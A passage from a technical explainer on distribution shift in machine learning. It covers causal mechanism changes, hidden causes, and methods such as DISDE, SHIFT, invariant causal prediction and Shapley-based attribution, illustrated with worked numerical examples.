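| How images get their colour | red: 50% → 50% | label 1 among red images: 90% → 10% | red among label-1 images: 90% → 10% | unchanged |
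| How many residents carry the bacterium | residents: 50% → 50% | infection among residents: 14% → 24% | residents among the infected: 50% → 63% | unchanged |
| Which coin tosses remain | first coin 1: 50% → 67% | second coin 1 when the first is 0: 50% → 100% | first coin 1 when the second is 0: 50% → 100% | unchanged |
| The threshold for diagnosis | over 60: 50% → 50% | diagnosis among over-60s: 40% → 70% | over-60s among the diagnosed: 80% → 70% | changed |

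Every row is a concept shift, but only the last changes the target's mechanism. The outbreak and the new guideline produce the same pattern, with P(X) fixed and both conditional distributions changed.

### Averaging over hidden causes

The outbreak is a case of a general formula. Let r be the values of the recorded causes and u the values of the hidden ones. In any environment e, the law of total probability gives

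P_e(y|r) = Σ_u P_e(y|r, u) P_e(u|r).

Since r and u together include all the direct causes of Y, the factor P_e(y|r, u) is the target's mechanism. If that mechanism is the same everywhere, its subscript can go:

P_e(y|r) = Σ_u P(y|r, u) P_e(u|r).

The observed relation is therefore an average of a fixed mechanism, with weights that depend on the environment. The formula allows r to include earlier causes, such as living in a nursing home, but not effects of the target, such as colour. Zuo and Wang (2026) use this formula in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* to show that P(Y|X) can change even when a predictor uses only causes of the target, if some causes are missing from the data.

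When a single hidden cause is either present or absent, the change in observed risk equals the change in the cause's prevalence multiplied by its effect. For the nursing-home residents, prevalence changes by 50 percentage points and the effect is 20 percentage points, so the observed risk changes by 10 percentage points. The observed risk always stays between 10% and 30%, so more carriers of this bacterium could not explain an infection rate of 40% at the second hospital, though some other hidden cause might.

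The weights P_e(u|r) can change even when the hidden cause is no more common than before. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024) studies cases in which the environment alters how a hidden cause influences the input. In the treatment example with 20% severe cases, suppose doctors still treat 32% of patients but stop considering severity when they choose them. Severe cases then make up 20% of both the treated and the untreated, and the recovery rate is 82% with treatment and 72% without, compared with 70% and 78% before. The treatment now appears helpful instead of harmful, although only the way doctors choose patients has changed.

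*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) concludes that a change in a variable's conditional distribution can be read as a change in its mechanism only if the distribution is conditioned on all the variables relevant to that mechanism.

Even when every cause is recorded, an unchanged mechanism can look changed if the fitted model has the wrong functional form. Suppose Y = X² in two environments, with X spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the first and from 2 to 3 in the second. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 1 in the first and 5 in the second. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (2024) distinguishes physical changes in a mechanism from apparent changes that come from observing different ranges. One can test for a physical change where the ranges overlap, but the ranges in this example do not overlap.

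Simulations by Barboza and colleagues may show the same effect. They estimated P(Y|X) by fitting a logistic regression to successive stretches of data, and the estimates changed even when only the distribution of a variable at the start of the causal graph had changed. Hidden variables in some of their graphs could explain this. But they also labeled each point by the nearest of several reference points, which can create boundaries that logistic regression can't reproduce.

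### Two explanations for the same data

A more common hidden cause and a changed target mechanism can produce exactly the same data. Suppose that Y = X + U in the original environment, where U is hidden and independent of X. There are two ways to reach a new environment:

- The mean of U rises by d, and Y is still X + U.
- U stays as it was, and the mechanism becomes Y = X + U + d.

In both cases, X has the same distribution, and Y given X = x is distributed as x + d plus the original U. The joint distribution of X and Y is therefore identical, so no statistical test on X and Y can distinguish the two explanations, however much data there is.

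The hospitals have the same problem. An infection rate of 24% among nursing-home residents fits either of these accounts:

| | Carriers | Risk for carriers | Risk for others | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 20% | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| Second hospital, if the bacterium spread | 70% | 30% | 10% | 24% |
| Second hospital, if surgery became riskier | 20% | 40% | 20% | 24% |

The hospital should either screen for the bacterium or review its operating theatres, depending on which account is true. Someone who only wants to predict infections at this hospital today may not need to know the cause, since the risk is 24% either way.

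Pearl and Bareinboim give an example in which the same ambiguity affects prediction. Researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know how well the treatment would work in New York. The treatment's effect depends on age, which neither city records, but both record language skills, which are related to age. The distribution of skills differs between the cities, and the recorded data fit two explanations. If the cities have the same age distribution but New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, the researchers have to adjust the result.

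Engineers who monitor deployed systems face this problem too. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that predicts which customers will leave. If recorded customer activity changes and no known outside factor explains it, the cause could be a fault in the company's data processing or a real change in behaviour, perhaps after the release of a new product feature. The paper's procedure labels this outcome "cannot determine". Data from several environments can sometimes narrow the options, but only with further assumptions about how mechanisms change.

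### Whether the distinction depends on the choice of variables

One could object that there is no fact about whether a mechanism changed, because any such change can be redescribed as a change in a missing variable. If Y follows f_A(X, U) in one environment and f_B(X, U) in another, add a variable K that equals A in the first and B in the second. Y then follows the same mechanism in both environments, and only K has changed. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) uses this construction to analyse several datasets as one, and says that the line between a system and its context "is a choice of the modeler".

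The sources disagree about what counts as a mechanism change. Barboza and colleagues describe a new tax that begins to affect demand for a product, and count it as a change in the structure of the causal graph. One could equally say that demand always depended on the tax, which used to be zero. Pearl and Bareinboim count a change in either the function fᵢ or the distribution of the noise Uᵢ as a difference in mechanism. By that standard, raising the mean of U in Y = X + U changes Y's mechanism if U is noise, but not if U is a variable in the graph.

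In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) argues that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that no set is the correct one.

A claim about mechanism change is incomplete without a list of the variables involved, as the objection says, but that doesn't make every list equally good. The two accounts of the second hospital make different predictions. Clearing the bacterium from every patient would lower the residents' infection rate to 10% if the bacterium had spread, but only to 20% if surgery had become riskier. The hospital could also test the residents for the bacterium, and would find 70% carriers in the first case and 20% in the second.

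The variable K lacks these advantages. It has only one value in each environment, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of everything else that differs between environments. It also can't be used to predict the infection rate at a third hospital, where K would take a new value. Using the bacterium instead gives a prediction that the hospital can check. If surgery is equally safe there and a share q of residents carry the bacterium, their infection rate should be 10% + q × 20%.

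Janzing and Garrido Mejia go further and define causal structure by the actions available. They say X causes Y if each basic action changes either X or its relation to Y, but not both. The distinction therefore depends on the set of actions, but it is no longer arbitrary. Someone who can replace the child and move the light barriers separately has a reason to treat the ball's starting position and the measurement of its speed as two mechanisms.

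Woodward, a philosopher who also explains causation through interventions, likewise argues that some variables are better than others for causal analysis. Total cholesterol is a common example of a poor choice. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a reader who finds that some diet studies link higher cholesterol to more heart disease and others to less. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which raises the risk, with HDL, which lowers it. If one diet raises LDL by 10 units and another raises HDL by 10, both raise total cholesterol equally but change the risk in opposite directions. The mechanism linking cholesterol to heart disease seems to differ between the studies until one records LDL and HDL separately.

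*Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* uses total cholesterol to argue that a variable can be unsuitable as a cause when it is unclear what changing it would involve. This ambiguity would remain even without hidden common causes or random error.

The reply works for the bacterium only because doctors could test for it or remove it. If nobody could measure or change U separately from the rest of the process, even in principle, a rise in U and an added constant d would have the same observable consequences, and the choice between them would be a matter of convenience.

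## Splitting a loss of accuracy between changed inputs and changed outcomes

A model may lose accuracy in a new environment because inputs it already predicted poorly have become more common, or because the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduced Distribution Shift Decomposition (DISDE), a method for dividing the loss of accuracy between these two sources. The result can be useful to a developer even before anyone knows which mechanism changed.

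### The shared distribution

Suppose a fixed classifier is applied in a training environment with input probabilities p(x) and a new environment with input probabilities q(x). Let R_p(x) be its average error on training cases with input x, and R_q(x) its average error on new cases with the same input. The classifier makes the same prediction for the same input, so any difference between R_p(x) and R_q(x) must come from a change in P(Y|X).

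Because P(Y|X) can be compared only on the overlap, Cai and colleagues compare the two errors on an imaginary population, the *shared distribution*, whose input probabilities are

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is large where both environments often produce x, and zero where either never does. Write E_p, E_s and E_q for averages over the training, shared and new inputs. The rise in error is then a sum of three terms:

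E_q[R_q] − E_p[R_p] = (E_s[R_p] − E_p[R_p]) + E_s[R_q − R_p] + (E_q[R_q] − E_s[R_q]).

The first term is the change in accuracy from replacing the training inputs with the shared ones under the old P(Y|X). The second is the change from replacing the old P(Y|X) with the new one on the shared inputs. The third is the change from replacing the shared inputs with the new ones under the new P(Y|X). We call the second the outcome term and the other two the input terms.

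Nobody has a sample from the shared distribution, so the method reweights real examples:

1. Pool equal numbers of inputs from both environments and train a second classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that an input x came from the new environment.
2. Give each training example the weight π(x) and each new example the weight 1 − π(x).
3. Average the errors with these weights. The training examples give E_s[R_p] and the new examples give E_s[R_q].
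4. Compute the ordinary average error in each environment, and subtract to get the three terms.

Inputs that clearly belong to one environment therefore get little weight. If the two samples differ in size, the weights can be corrected for this. Ye and colleagues also trained a network to predict the environment, but they included the label as an input because they were looking for features whose relation to the label had changed. Here the second classifier must not be given the label, since the weights should equalise only the inputs.

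When the overlap is small, a few examples carry almost all the weight and the estimates become noisy. In a supplement to the published paper, Cai and colleagues recommend looking at π(x) for this reason. If the second classifier is nearly always right and confident, the datasets may have no comparable cases. A column that records which dataset a case came from would make the classifier right and confident in this way, so it has to be left out of the inputs.

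### The coloured digits again

In the running example, the error of the rule that follows colour rises from 0.1 to 0.9. With label noise, shape and colour agree in 70% of training images and 30% of test images, so π(x) is 0.3 when they agree and 0.7 when they disagree. After weighting, they agree in half of the images in both environments. Without label noise, they agree in 90% of training images and 10% of test images before weighting, and in half of both after weighting.

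| Version and environment | Error when shape and colour agree | Error when they disagree | Error on the environment's own inputs | Error on the shared inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise, training | 0.036 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.143 |
| Label noise, testing | 0.75 | 0.964 | 0.9 | 0.857 |
| No label noise, training | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| No label noise, testing | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With label noise, the outcome term is 0.857 − 0.143 = 0.714 and each input term is 0.043. Without it, the outcome term is 0 and each input term is 0.4.

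The process that colours the images changed in the same way in both versions, and the rule lost the same amount of accuracy, but DISDE assigns 89% of the loss to P(Y|X) in one version and none of it in the other. Both results are correct, because P(Y|X) stays fixed when shape determines the label. If colour is the only recorded input, DISDE assigns the whole 0.8 loss to P(Y|X) in both versions. The method shows where the loss arises for a given set of inputs, but it doesn't identify which mechanism changed.

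Refining the estimator could not fix this, because DISDE uses only the recorded data. It would give the same split for the second hospital whether the bacterium had spread or surgery had become riskier.

### Three clinics with the same loss

The fever rule's accuracy fell from 92% to 87.5% at all three clinics that adopted it. DISDE can tell the clinics apart, especially if one runs it twice. Cai and colleagues point out that any variable can replace X in the formulas. If the label replaces it, the method splits the loss between P(Y) and P(X|Y). The table gives both this split and the one between P(X) and P(Y|X), in percentage points, with the two terms for the marginal distribution added together.

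| Clinic | Due to P(X) | Due to P(Y\|X) | Due to P(Y) | Due to P(X\|Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | −0.2 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Telephone screening | 4.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 4.7 |
| Laboratory test | 0 | 4.5 | −0.9 | 5.4 |

The zeros mean that the epidemic clinic's loss is what a pure label shift would produce, and the telephone clinic's loss is what a pure covariate shift would produce. The laboratory clinic's loss fits neither. Its diagnosis was redefined, but a hidden cause that became more common could produce the same pattern.

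The size of a term is less reliable than its presence or absence. For the epidemic clinic, two other shared distributions that Cai and colleagues consider give outcome terms of 4.1 and 5.5 points instead of 4.7. They report that such choices rarely change the qualitative conclusion, which is consistent with these numbers. But comparing R_p and R_q on the epidemic clinic's own inputs gives 1.1 points, and using the original clinic's inputs gives 7.1. The results differ this much because the epidemic lowered the rule's error from 20% to 6% among feverish patients but raised it from 5% to 17% among the rest, so the average change depends heavily on the proportion of feverish patients.

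A large outcome term also doesn't mean that retraining would help. At the laboratory clinic, it accounts for the entire loss of accuracy, yet no rule based on fever alone does better there. To address this, the supplement splits *regret*, the model's error minus that of the best model for the same environment. Regret is zero at all three clinics. For the colour rule on noisy digits, regret rises from 0 to 0.8, because a rule that reversed the colours would be wrong on only 10% of test images.

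### Using the terms to choose a repair

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that predict whether a person has a job, using US census data from 2018. In one case, they trained a model on data from West Virginia and used it in Maryland, deliberately leaving education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so omitting it makes P(Y|X) differ between the states, as the averaging formula for hidden causes implies. In two other cases, they distorted the ages in the training data.

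| Training data | Where the loss arose | Repair | Accuracy in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, education withheld | substantial outcome term | add education | 61% → 70% |
| Only people up to 25 | mainly the second input term | collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 | input terms, with a larger first term than in the previous case | reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

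Adding education as an input raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, which matched the original model's accuracy in West Virginia. This is good evidence that DISDE can detect a shift in a hidden variable, since the researchers had deliberately created one. It is weaker evidence that a developer could find the missing variable, because the method doesn't identify it. Some of the nine-point gain may also be unrelated to the shift, since a useful new input tends to raise accuracy everywhere.

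The two age experiments show why it can help to keep the input terms separate. A model trained on no one over 25 needs data on older people, but if it was trained on too few of them, reweighting the existing data may be enough. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two terms is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest treating them as similar in practice.

Their other case is classifying satellite images by land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, with a different mix of regions. A network trained in the ordinary way loses accuracy on the test images. So does a *domain-adversarial neural network* (DANN), which is meant to prevent the loss by learning features that predict the training labels but have similar distributions in both environments. To find out why, the researchers put each network's learned features in place of X.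 For ordinary training, most of the loss came from changes in how often the features occurred. DANN reduced that part of the loss, but the outcome term grew much larger, and accuracy on the new images was no better than with ordinary training.

This can happen with the noisy digits. Colour has the same distribution in both environments, and so does shape, but their joint distribution differs. Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so a method that can keep only one of them would keep colour. The loss from changed inputs then disappears, and the outcome term rises from 0.714 to the full 0.8.

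### How common each kind of loss is

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced *WhyShift*, a collection of tabular datasets (data in rows and columns, like a hospital register), to see which shifts occur in practice. They built it partly because older tabular benchmarks seemed to contain little concept shift. In five of those older benchmarks, a model trained on the largest group by sex and race did almost as well on the smallest group as a model trained for that group.

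WhyShift uses states, cities and years as environments. Three of its five tasks are to predict, from US census data, whether a person earns over $50,000, has moved house in the past year, or has public health insurance. The other two are to predict whether a traffic accident was severe and whether a taxi ride took over half an hour. The researchers trained 22 methods with 200 settings each, then applied DISDE to the best model from XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. For the R² in the table, a straight line is fitted to predict target accuracy from source accuracy across all the trained models. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that this line accounts for.

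| Task, source → target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Insurance, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
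| Income, mostly young → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Where concept shift dominates, a model's accuracy on the distribution it was trained on predicts its accuracy on other distributions much less well, which is an exception to accuracy on the line. But among the top five rows, the link is not weaker when P(Y|X) accounts for a larger share of the loss, and the row with the smallest share has the lowest R². One of the two rows with a strong link also uses an artificial shift, because Liu and colleagues found so little covariate shift in their data that they had to create some by resampling Californians by age.

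They picked these seven pairs by hand to show a range. For the whole collection, they report in the introduction that P(Y|X) is the main source of loss in 80% of 169 pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, and Namkoong repeats this figure in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*. In the results section, they instead give 87.2%, and add that P(Y|X) accounts for more than 60% of the loss in 70.2% of pairs.

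The number 169 seems to be a slip. The six natural settings have 50, 50, 50, 13, 3 and 3 possible targets, so 169 is the total number of pairs, including any where accuracy didn't drop. No whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2%, but 41 out of 47 does, and 33 out of 47 gives 70.2%, so the percentages may describe only 47 badly affected pairs. The pairs aren't independent, since up to 50 share a source state, but both percentages are still large majorities.

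Liu and colleagues later revised the study under a new title. The version of August 2025 covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, and concept shift remains the most common kind. (The detailed figures above come from the 2023 versions.)

WhyShift conjectures that this happens because tables leave out variables. A census row has nothing about the local economy, whereas a photograph usually contains most of the information needed to label it. The paper has no image data to test this, but in one of its cases a missing variable can be added back.

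### English in Puerto Rico

The income model was trained on 20,000 Californians and then used to predict who in Puerto Rico earned over $50,000. Almost all of its loss of accuracy came from a change in P(Y|X). To find the people for whom P(Y|X) differed, Liu and colleagues weighted both samples to the shared distribution and trained one model on each. They then fitted a small decision tree to predict how much the two models disagreed. According to the tree, the models disagreed most about university graduates working roughly full time in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

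These jobs depend on communication, and people in Puerto Rico mostly speak Spanish, so the researchers suspected that language was the cause. The census survey had asked about English proficiency, but the income dataset didn't include it. They added it and retrained the model.

| Inputs | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Puerto Rico | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.7% | 71.4% | 10.3 |
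| With English proficiency | 81.8% | 79.7% | 2.1 |

(The conference version prints accuracies that give drops of 9.6 and 1.8 points, although its captions still give 10.3 and 2.1.)

This is better evidence than the Maryland repair because nobody had planted the missing variable and because accuracy in California barely moved, so the new input did not simply improve predictions everywhere. Target accuracy improved for all 22 methods. In South Dakota, however, adding English proficiency made no significant difference. The Californian model lost 9.9 points there, and DISDE assigned 65% of that loss to P(Y|X), so South Dakota's concept shift must have some other source.

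A smaller drop does not by itself prove that language was the hidden variable. Suppose that 10% of Californians with a certain job and education speak poor English, compared with 80% of Puerto Ricans. Without the language variable, the model predicts a high income for all of them. With it, the model predicts a high income only for those who speak English well. (These figures are invented.)

| | High income, good English | High income, poor English | Accuracy without English | Accuracy with English | Outcome term with English |
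|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 60% | 30% | 57% | 61% | – |
| Puerto Rico, if language explains the difference | 60% | 30% | 36% | 68% | 0 points |
| Puerto Rico, if everyone's wages are lower | 36% | 36% | 36% | 58% | 18 points |

In the last row, English has no effect on income in Puerto Rico, yet adding it to the model still shrinks the drop in accuracy from 21 points to under 3. The model learned from the California data to predict lower incomes for people with poor English, and in Puerto Rico this happens to correct predictions that were too high for another reason. The coincidence is visible in the outcome term, which falls from 21 points to 0 when English is added if language explains the drop, but only to 18 if it doesn't.

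Liu and colleagues report that the loss due to P(Y|X) fell substantially, which favours the language account. English proficiency could still be a proxy for something else, such as where people went to school, provided that the proxy works the same way in both places. They call English proficiency a possible cause and describe the case study as a heuristic illustration. A proxy is good enough for predicting incomes in Puerto Rico, but someone who hoped to raise incomes there by teaching English would need to know whether proficiency itself affects income.

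They also tried a repair that needs no theory about the missing variable. Adding labelled records for 250 Puerto Ricans to the training data helped more when the records were drawn only from the group where the two models disagreed than when they were drawn at random.

### Subgroups and variables that carry the loss

An average can hide changes that cancel out, as in the epidemic clinic example. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that looks for subgroups with a large loss of accuracy. The user sets the smallest subgroup size that matters, say 5% of cases, and the largest tolerable loss. SHIFT then runs two rounds of tests.

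The first round tests whether any subgroup of that size has lost too much accuracy because of changed inputs, and separately whether any has because of changed outcomes. For outcomes, SHIFT uses half of the data to estimate the model's error at each input in both environments, and groups the inputs where the error rose by more than the tolerance. It then tests this group's loss of accuracy on the other half. If SHIFT used the same data for both steps, it would find a group that appears to have lost too much accuracy in almost any dataset.

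In the second round, SHIFT looks for the variables responsible. For each candidate set of variables, it works out how much accuracy every subgroup would have lost if only those variables had shifted, or if only their relation to the outcome had changed. It rejects a candidate that leaves too much of some subgroup's loss unexplained, and flags the rest for a person to investigate. A flagged candidate is therefore an explanation that the data did not rule out, and a small dataset may rule out very few. Singh, Xia and colleagues had earlier divided the total loss by variable in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, but the SHIFT paper says that this approach needs unrealistically large datasets.

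In one of the two case studies, accuracy on the insurance task fell by an average of 13.7 points from Nebraska to Louisiana. It fell by 19.4 points in the subgroup that the outcome test found, which was about half of the Louisiana sample. Demographic variables could explain both the loss from changed inputs and the loss from changed outcomes. Singh and colleagues then compared updates by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random insured person above a random uninsured one. Retraining on everything raised AUC from 69.2% to 73.0%, and an update limited to the affected subgroup and the demographic variables raised it to 74.8%. The confidence intervals of the two updates overlap, so the advantage of the limited update is uncertain.

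In the other case, a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to one that serves mainly poorer patients. SHIFT found a subgroup, 42% of patients, for whom changed inputs had lowered accuracy by 15.4 points. It ranked the number of visits to the emergency department as the most likely cause of both kinds of shift. The researchers checked the data and found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected the difference, the test for changed inputs no longer found a significant loss.

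So part of the apparent difference between the two patient populations came from how somebody had filled in a column. Statistical analysis could identify the column, but a person had to read the extraction procedure to find out what was wrong with it.

### Testing P(Y|X) directly

One can also skip accuracy and test directly whether P(Y|X) differs between environments. This conditional two-sample test checks whether, among cases with the same input, knowing the environment helps to predict the outcome. With a single yes-or-no input, it takes a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the original clinic and the laboratory clinic each have 200 patients with a fever, and 80% of these patients have flu at one clinic and 50% at the other. The standard error of the difference is about 4.5 percentage points, so a 30-point gap is far too large to be chance.

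With many inputs, hardly any two cases match exactly, so the test has to rely on similar cases. Kernel conditional independence tests do this with a smooth measure of similarity, but similarity becomes a poor guide as the number of inputs grows. Singh and colleagues simulated data with ten inputs, in which the outcomes changed only for cases with extreme values of one input. With 8,000 examples per environment, a kernel test detected the change in 26% of the simulated datasets and SHIFT detected it in 56%. Both tests often missed the change, so a negative result from either does not prove that nothing changed.

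A positive result can also mislead, because a test for any difference will eventually find one that doesn't matter. In another simulation, several standard tests for changed inputs flagged a variable that had shifted slightly but had no effect on the outcome or the model's predictions. This is the main argument for measuring lost accuracy instead. But testing for any difference is more useful to a developer who plans to train a new model, since a change that doesn't hurt the current model may hurt the next one.

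All these methods need labelled cases from the new environment. Cai and colleagues consider a common situation, in which a developer has enough labels to evaluate a model but too few to train one. Without any labels, only the first input term can be estimated, because it combines the old errors with the new inputs. For the noisy coloured digits, that term accounts for 0.043 of the 0.8 loss of accuracy.

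## Finding which mechanism changed

DISDE and SHIFT compare P(Y|X) across environments, where X is whatever inputs the data contain, so a change in P(Y|X) may not be a change in any mechanism. With a causal graph, an analyst can check the mechanisms one at a time and, if several have changed, estimate how much each contributed.

### One test per variable

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, combine the data from two environments and add a column A that records where each case came from. For each variable Xⱼ with direct causes PAⱼ, they test whether

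Xⱼ ⫫ A | PAⱼ,

which means that among cases with the same direct causes, A gives no further information about Xⱼ. If the data contradict this, the mechanism of Xⱼ differs between the environments. For a variable with no causes in the graph, the test compares its plain distribution in the two samples.

This is the same conditional two-sample test with different variables held fixed. In the coloured digits, shape influences the label and the label influences colour, so there are three tests, one for each variable.

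| Mechanism | Quantity compared | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | digits from 5 up | 50% | 50% |
| Label, given shape | label 1 among digits from 5 up | 75% | 75% |
| Colour, given label | red among images with label 1 | 90% | 10% |

Only colour fails. Someone who tested the label given both shape and colour would find a large change too, and might blame the labelling.

The tests also distinguish a change that starts at a variable from one passed on by its causes. If a hospital begins to admit older patients, their average blood pressure will probably rise. The distributions of age and blood pressure both change, but if blood pressure depends on age as before, only the test on age should find a difference.

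Finding no difference in a test does not show that a mechanism is stable. In the nursing-home example, 14% of residents got an infection at one hospital and 24% at the other. With 50 residents from each, a standard test at the 5% level would detect a gap of that size only about one time in four. With 500 from each, it would do so about 98% of the time. Even if both samples of 50 had a rate of 14%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −14 to +14 percentage points. An analyst who needs a mechanism to be stable should decide how large a change would matter, then check whether the interval excludes changes that large.

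### Searching for stable sets of inputs

Often nobody knows the graph. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn the test around. They assume that the target's mechanism is the same in every environment, and ask which inputs could be its direct causes. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, has two steps:

1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test whether the distribution of the target given those inputs is the same in all environments.
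2. Report the inputs that belong to every subset that passed.

If the assumption holds and the tests use a 5% significance level, the true set of direct causes passes at least 95% of the time. Whenever it passes, every reported input is a direct cause, because step 2 keeps only the inputs that appear in every passing subset. The method can still miss some direct causes.

It does so with the coloured digits. The table gives the chance of label 1 in training, in testing, and in an invented third environment where 80% of digits are 5 or higher and colours follow the testing pattern.

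| Inputs held fixed | Images compared | Training | Testing | Third environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | all | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| shape | digits from 5 up | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| colour | red | 90% | 10% | 17% |
| shape and colour | red digits from 5 up | 96% | 25% | 25% |

With only the first two environments, both the empty set and shape pass, but they have no input in common, so the method reports nothing. The third environment eliminates the empty set and leaves shape as the only answer. The analyst needed an environment in which shape was distributed differently to identify it as a cause.

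For the same reason, a single environment always gives an empty answer, apart from chance errors. Merging similar environments gives each test more data, but it can remove the differences that would have ruled out a wrong subset.

Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets in each of 100 settings. Their method, invariant causal prediction, kept the rate of false causes at about 5% or lower, while the rate for each of the other methods reached 40% or more in some settings. Because it was cautious, invariant causal prediction was the best at recovering exactly the right causes in only 23 of the settings, while a rival method, LiNGAM, was the best in 54.

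They also applied it to yeast, treating 160 normal samples as one environment and samples from 1,479 strains, each lacking one gene, as another. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more among the altered strains, so the empty set fails. Among samples with the same activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the activity of YMR321C doesn't differ significantly between the environments, which makes YPL273W a plausible cause of it. When they looked for the causes of a gene's activity, they left out the strain that lacked that gene, because deleting a gene replaces its mechanism.

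If the target's mechanism does change, the true causes normally fail the test, and often every other subset does too. These failures indicate a problem but don't identify it, because a hidden cause or a regression of the wrong form can also produce them. If an analyst can assume that the target's mechanism changed in at most a few environments, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting any subset that is stable across the rest. The environments left out are then the first places to look for the change.

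### Dividing a change among mechanisms

When several mechanisms have changed, tests don't show how much each one mattered. Budhathoki and colleagues estimate this by replacing the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and recording how the target changes at each step.

Suppose that X is whether a student took a preparation course and Y is whether the student passed an exam. From one year to the next, the share of students who take the course rises from 20% to 60%, and their pass rate rises from 50% to 70%. The pass rate among other students stays at 10%. (These figures are invented.) The overall pass rate goes from

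0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46,

a rise of 0.28. The analyst can replace the two mechanisms in either order.

| Order | Pass rate after one replacement | Assigned to P(X) | Assigned to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X) first | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| P(Y\|X) first | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The data are the same in every row, but attendance accounts for 57% of the rise when it is replaced first and 86% when it is replaced last. More attendance alone would have added 0.16, and a better course alone would have added 0.04. The remaining 0.08 arises only because the extra students took the improved course. Each order credits all of this 0.08 to the mechanism replaced last, and averaging the two orders splits it equally between attendance and the course.

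This average is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff fairly among cooperating players. For n mechanisms, the contribution of mechanism j is

φⱼ = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)].

Here T runs over all sets of mechanisms that exclude j, |T| is the number of mechanisms in T, and v(T) is the change in the target after replacing only the mechanisms in T. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the mechanisms in T come before j. The contributions add up to the total change, and a mechanism that stayed the same contributes zero.

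In practice, two samples never give exactly the same estimates, so an unchanged mechanism may be assigned a small contribution by chance. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore suggest running the tests first and assigning zero to any mechanism for which no difference is detected. In a small sample, this rule will also assign zero to some mechanisms that did change.

Contributions can have opposite signs. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, describe an online service whose overall success rate falls from 71.4% to 66.7%, although the rate rises at both of its data centres. By their counts, it goes from 80% to 90% at one and from 50% to 55% at the other, but requests to the weaker centre jump from 20 to 100 while the stronger one still gets 50. Treating the data centre as a cause of success gives Shapley values of −12.4 points for the mix of requests and +7.6 points for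 the centres' performance. (Their own method divides the change among the counts at each centre. It needs no causal graph, but it doesn't identify mechanisms.)

The answer also depends on whether the analyst wants to explain the change in the whole joint distribution or only the change in the pass rate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, splits the change in the joint distribution into one term per mechanism, and the terms are the same whatever order the mechanisms are changed in. For the exam, the terms are 0.382 for attendance and 0.049 for the pass mechanism, or 89% and 11% of the total. The Shapley values for the pass rate attribute 71% of the change to attendance and 29% to the pass mechanism.

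Budhathoki and colleagues also compared men and women in 30,718 US census records from 1994, using a graph in which education affects occupation and both affect income. Most of the gap in how many earned over $50,000 came from differences in P(occupation | education), and almost none came from the income mechanism. This doesn't show that men and women in the same job were paid equally, because the data only show whether someone earned over $50,000, and the graph leaves out factors such as hours worked. It also doesn't explain why occupations differed. Budhathoki and colleagues mention field of study and caring responsibilities, which would both be hidden causes in their graph.

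### The order of replacement

In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), who include two of the method's inventors, argue that averaging includes causally impossible orders. They instead replace a cause's mechanism before its effect's mechanism. For the exam, this assigns 0.16 to attendance and 0.12 to the pass mechanism.

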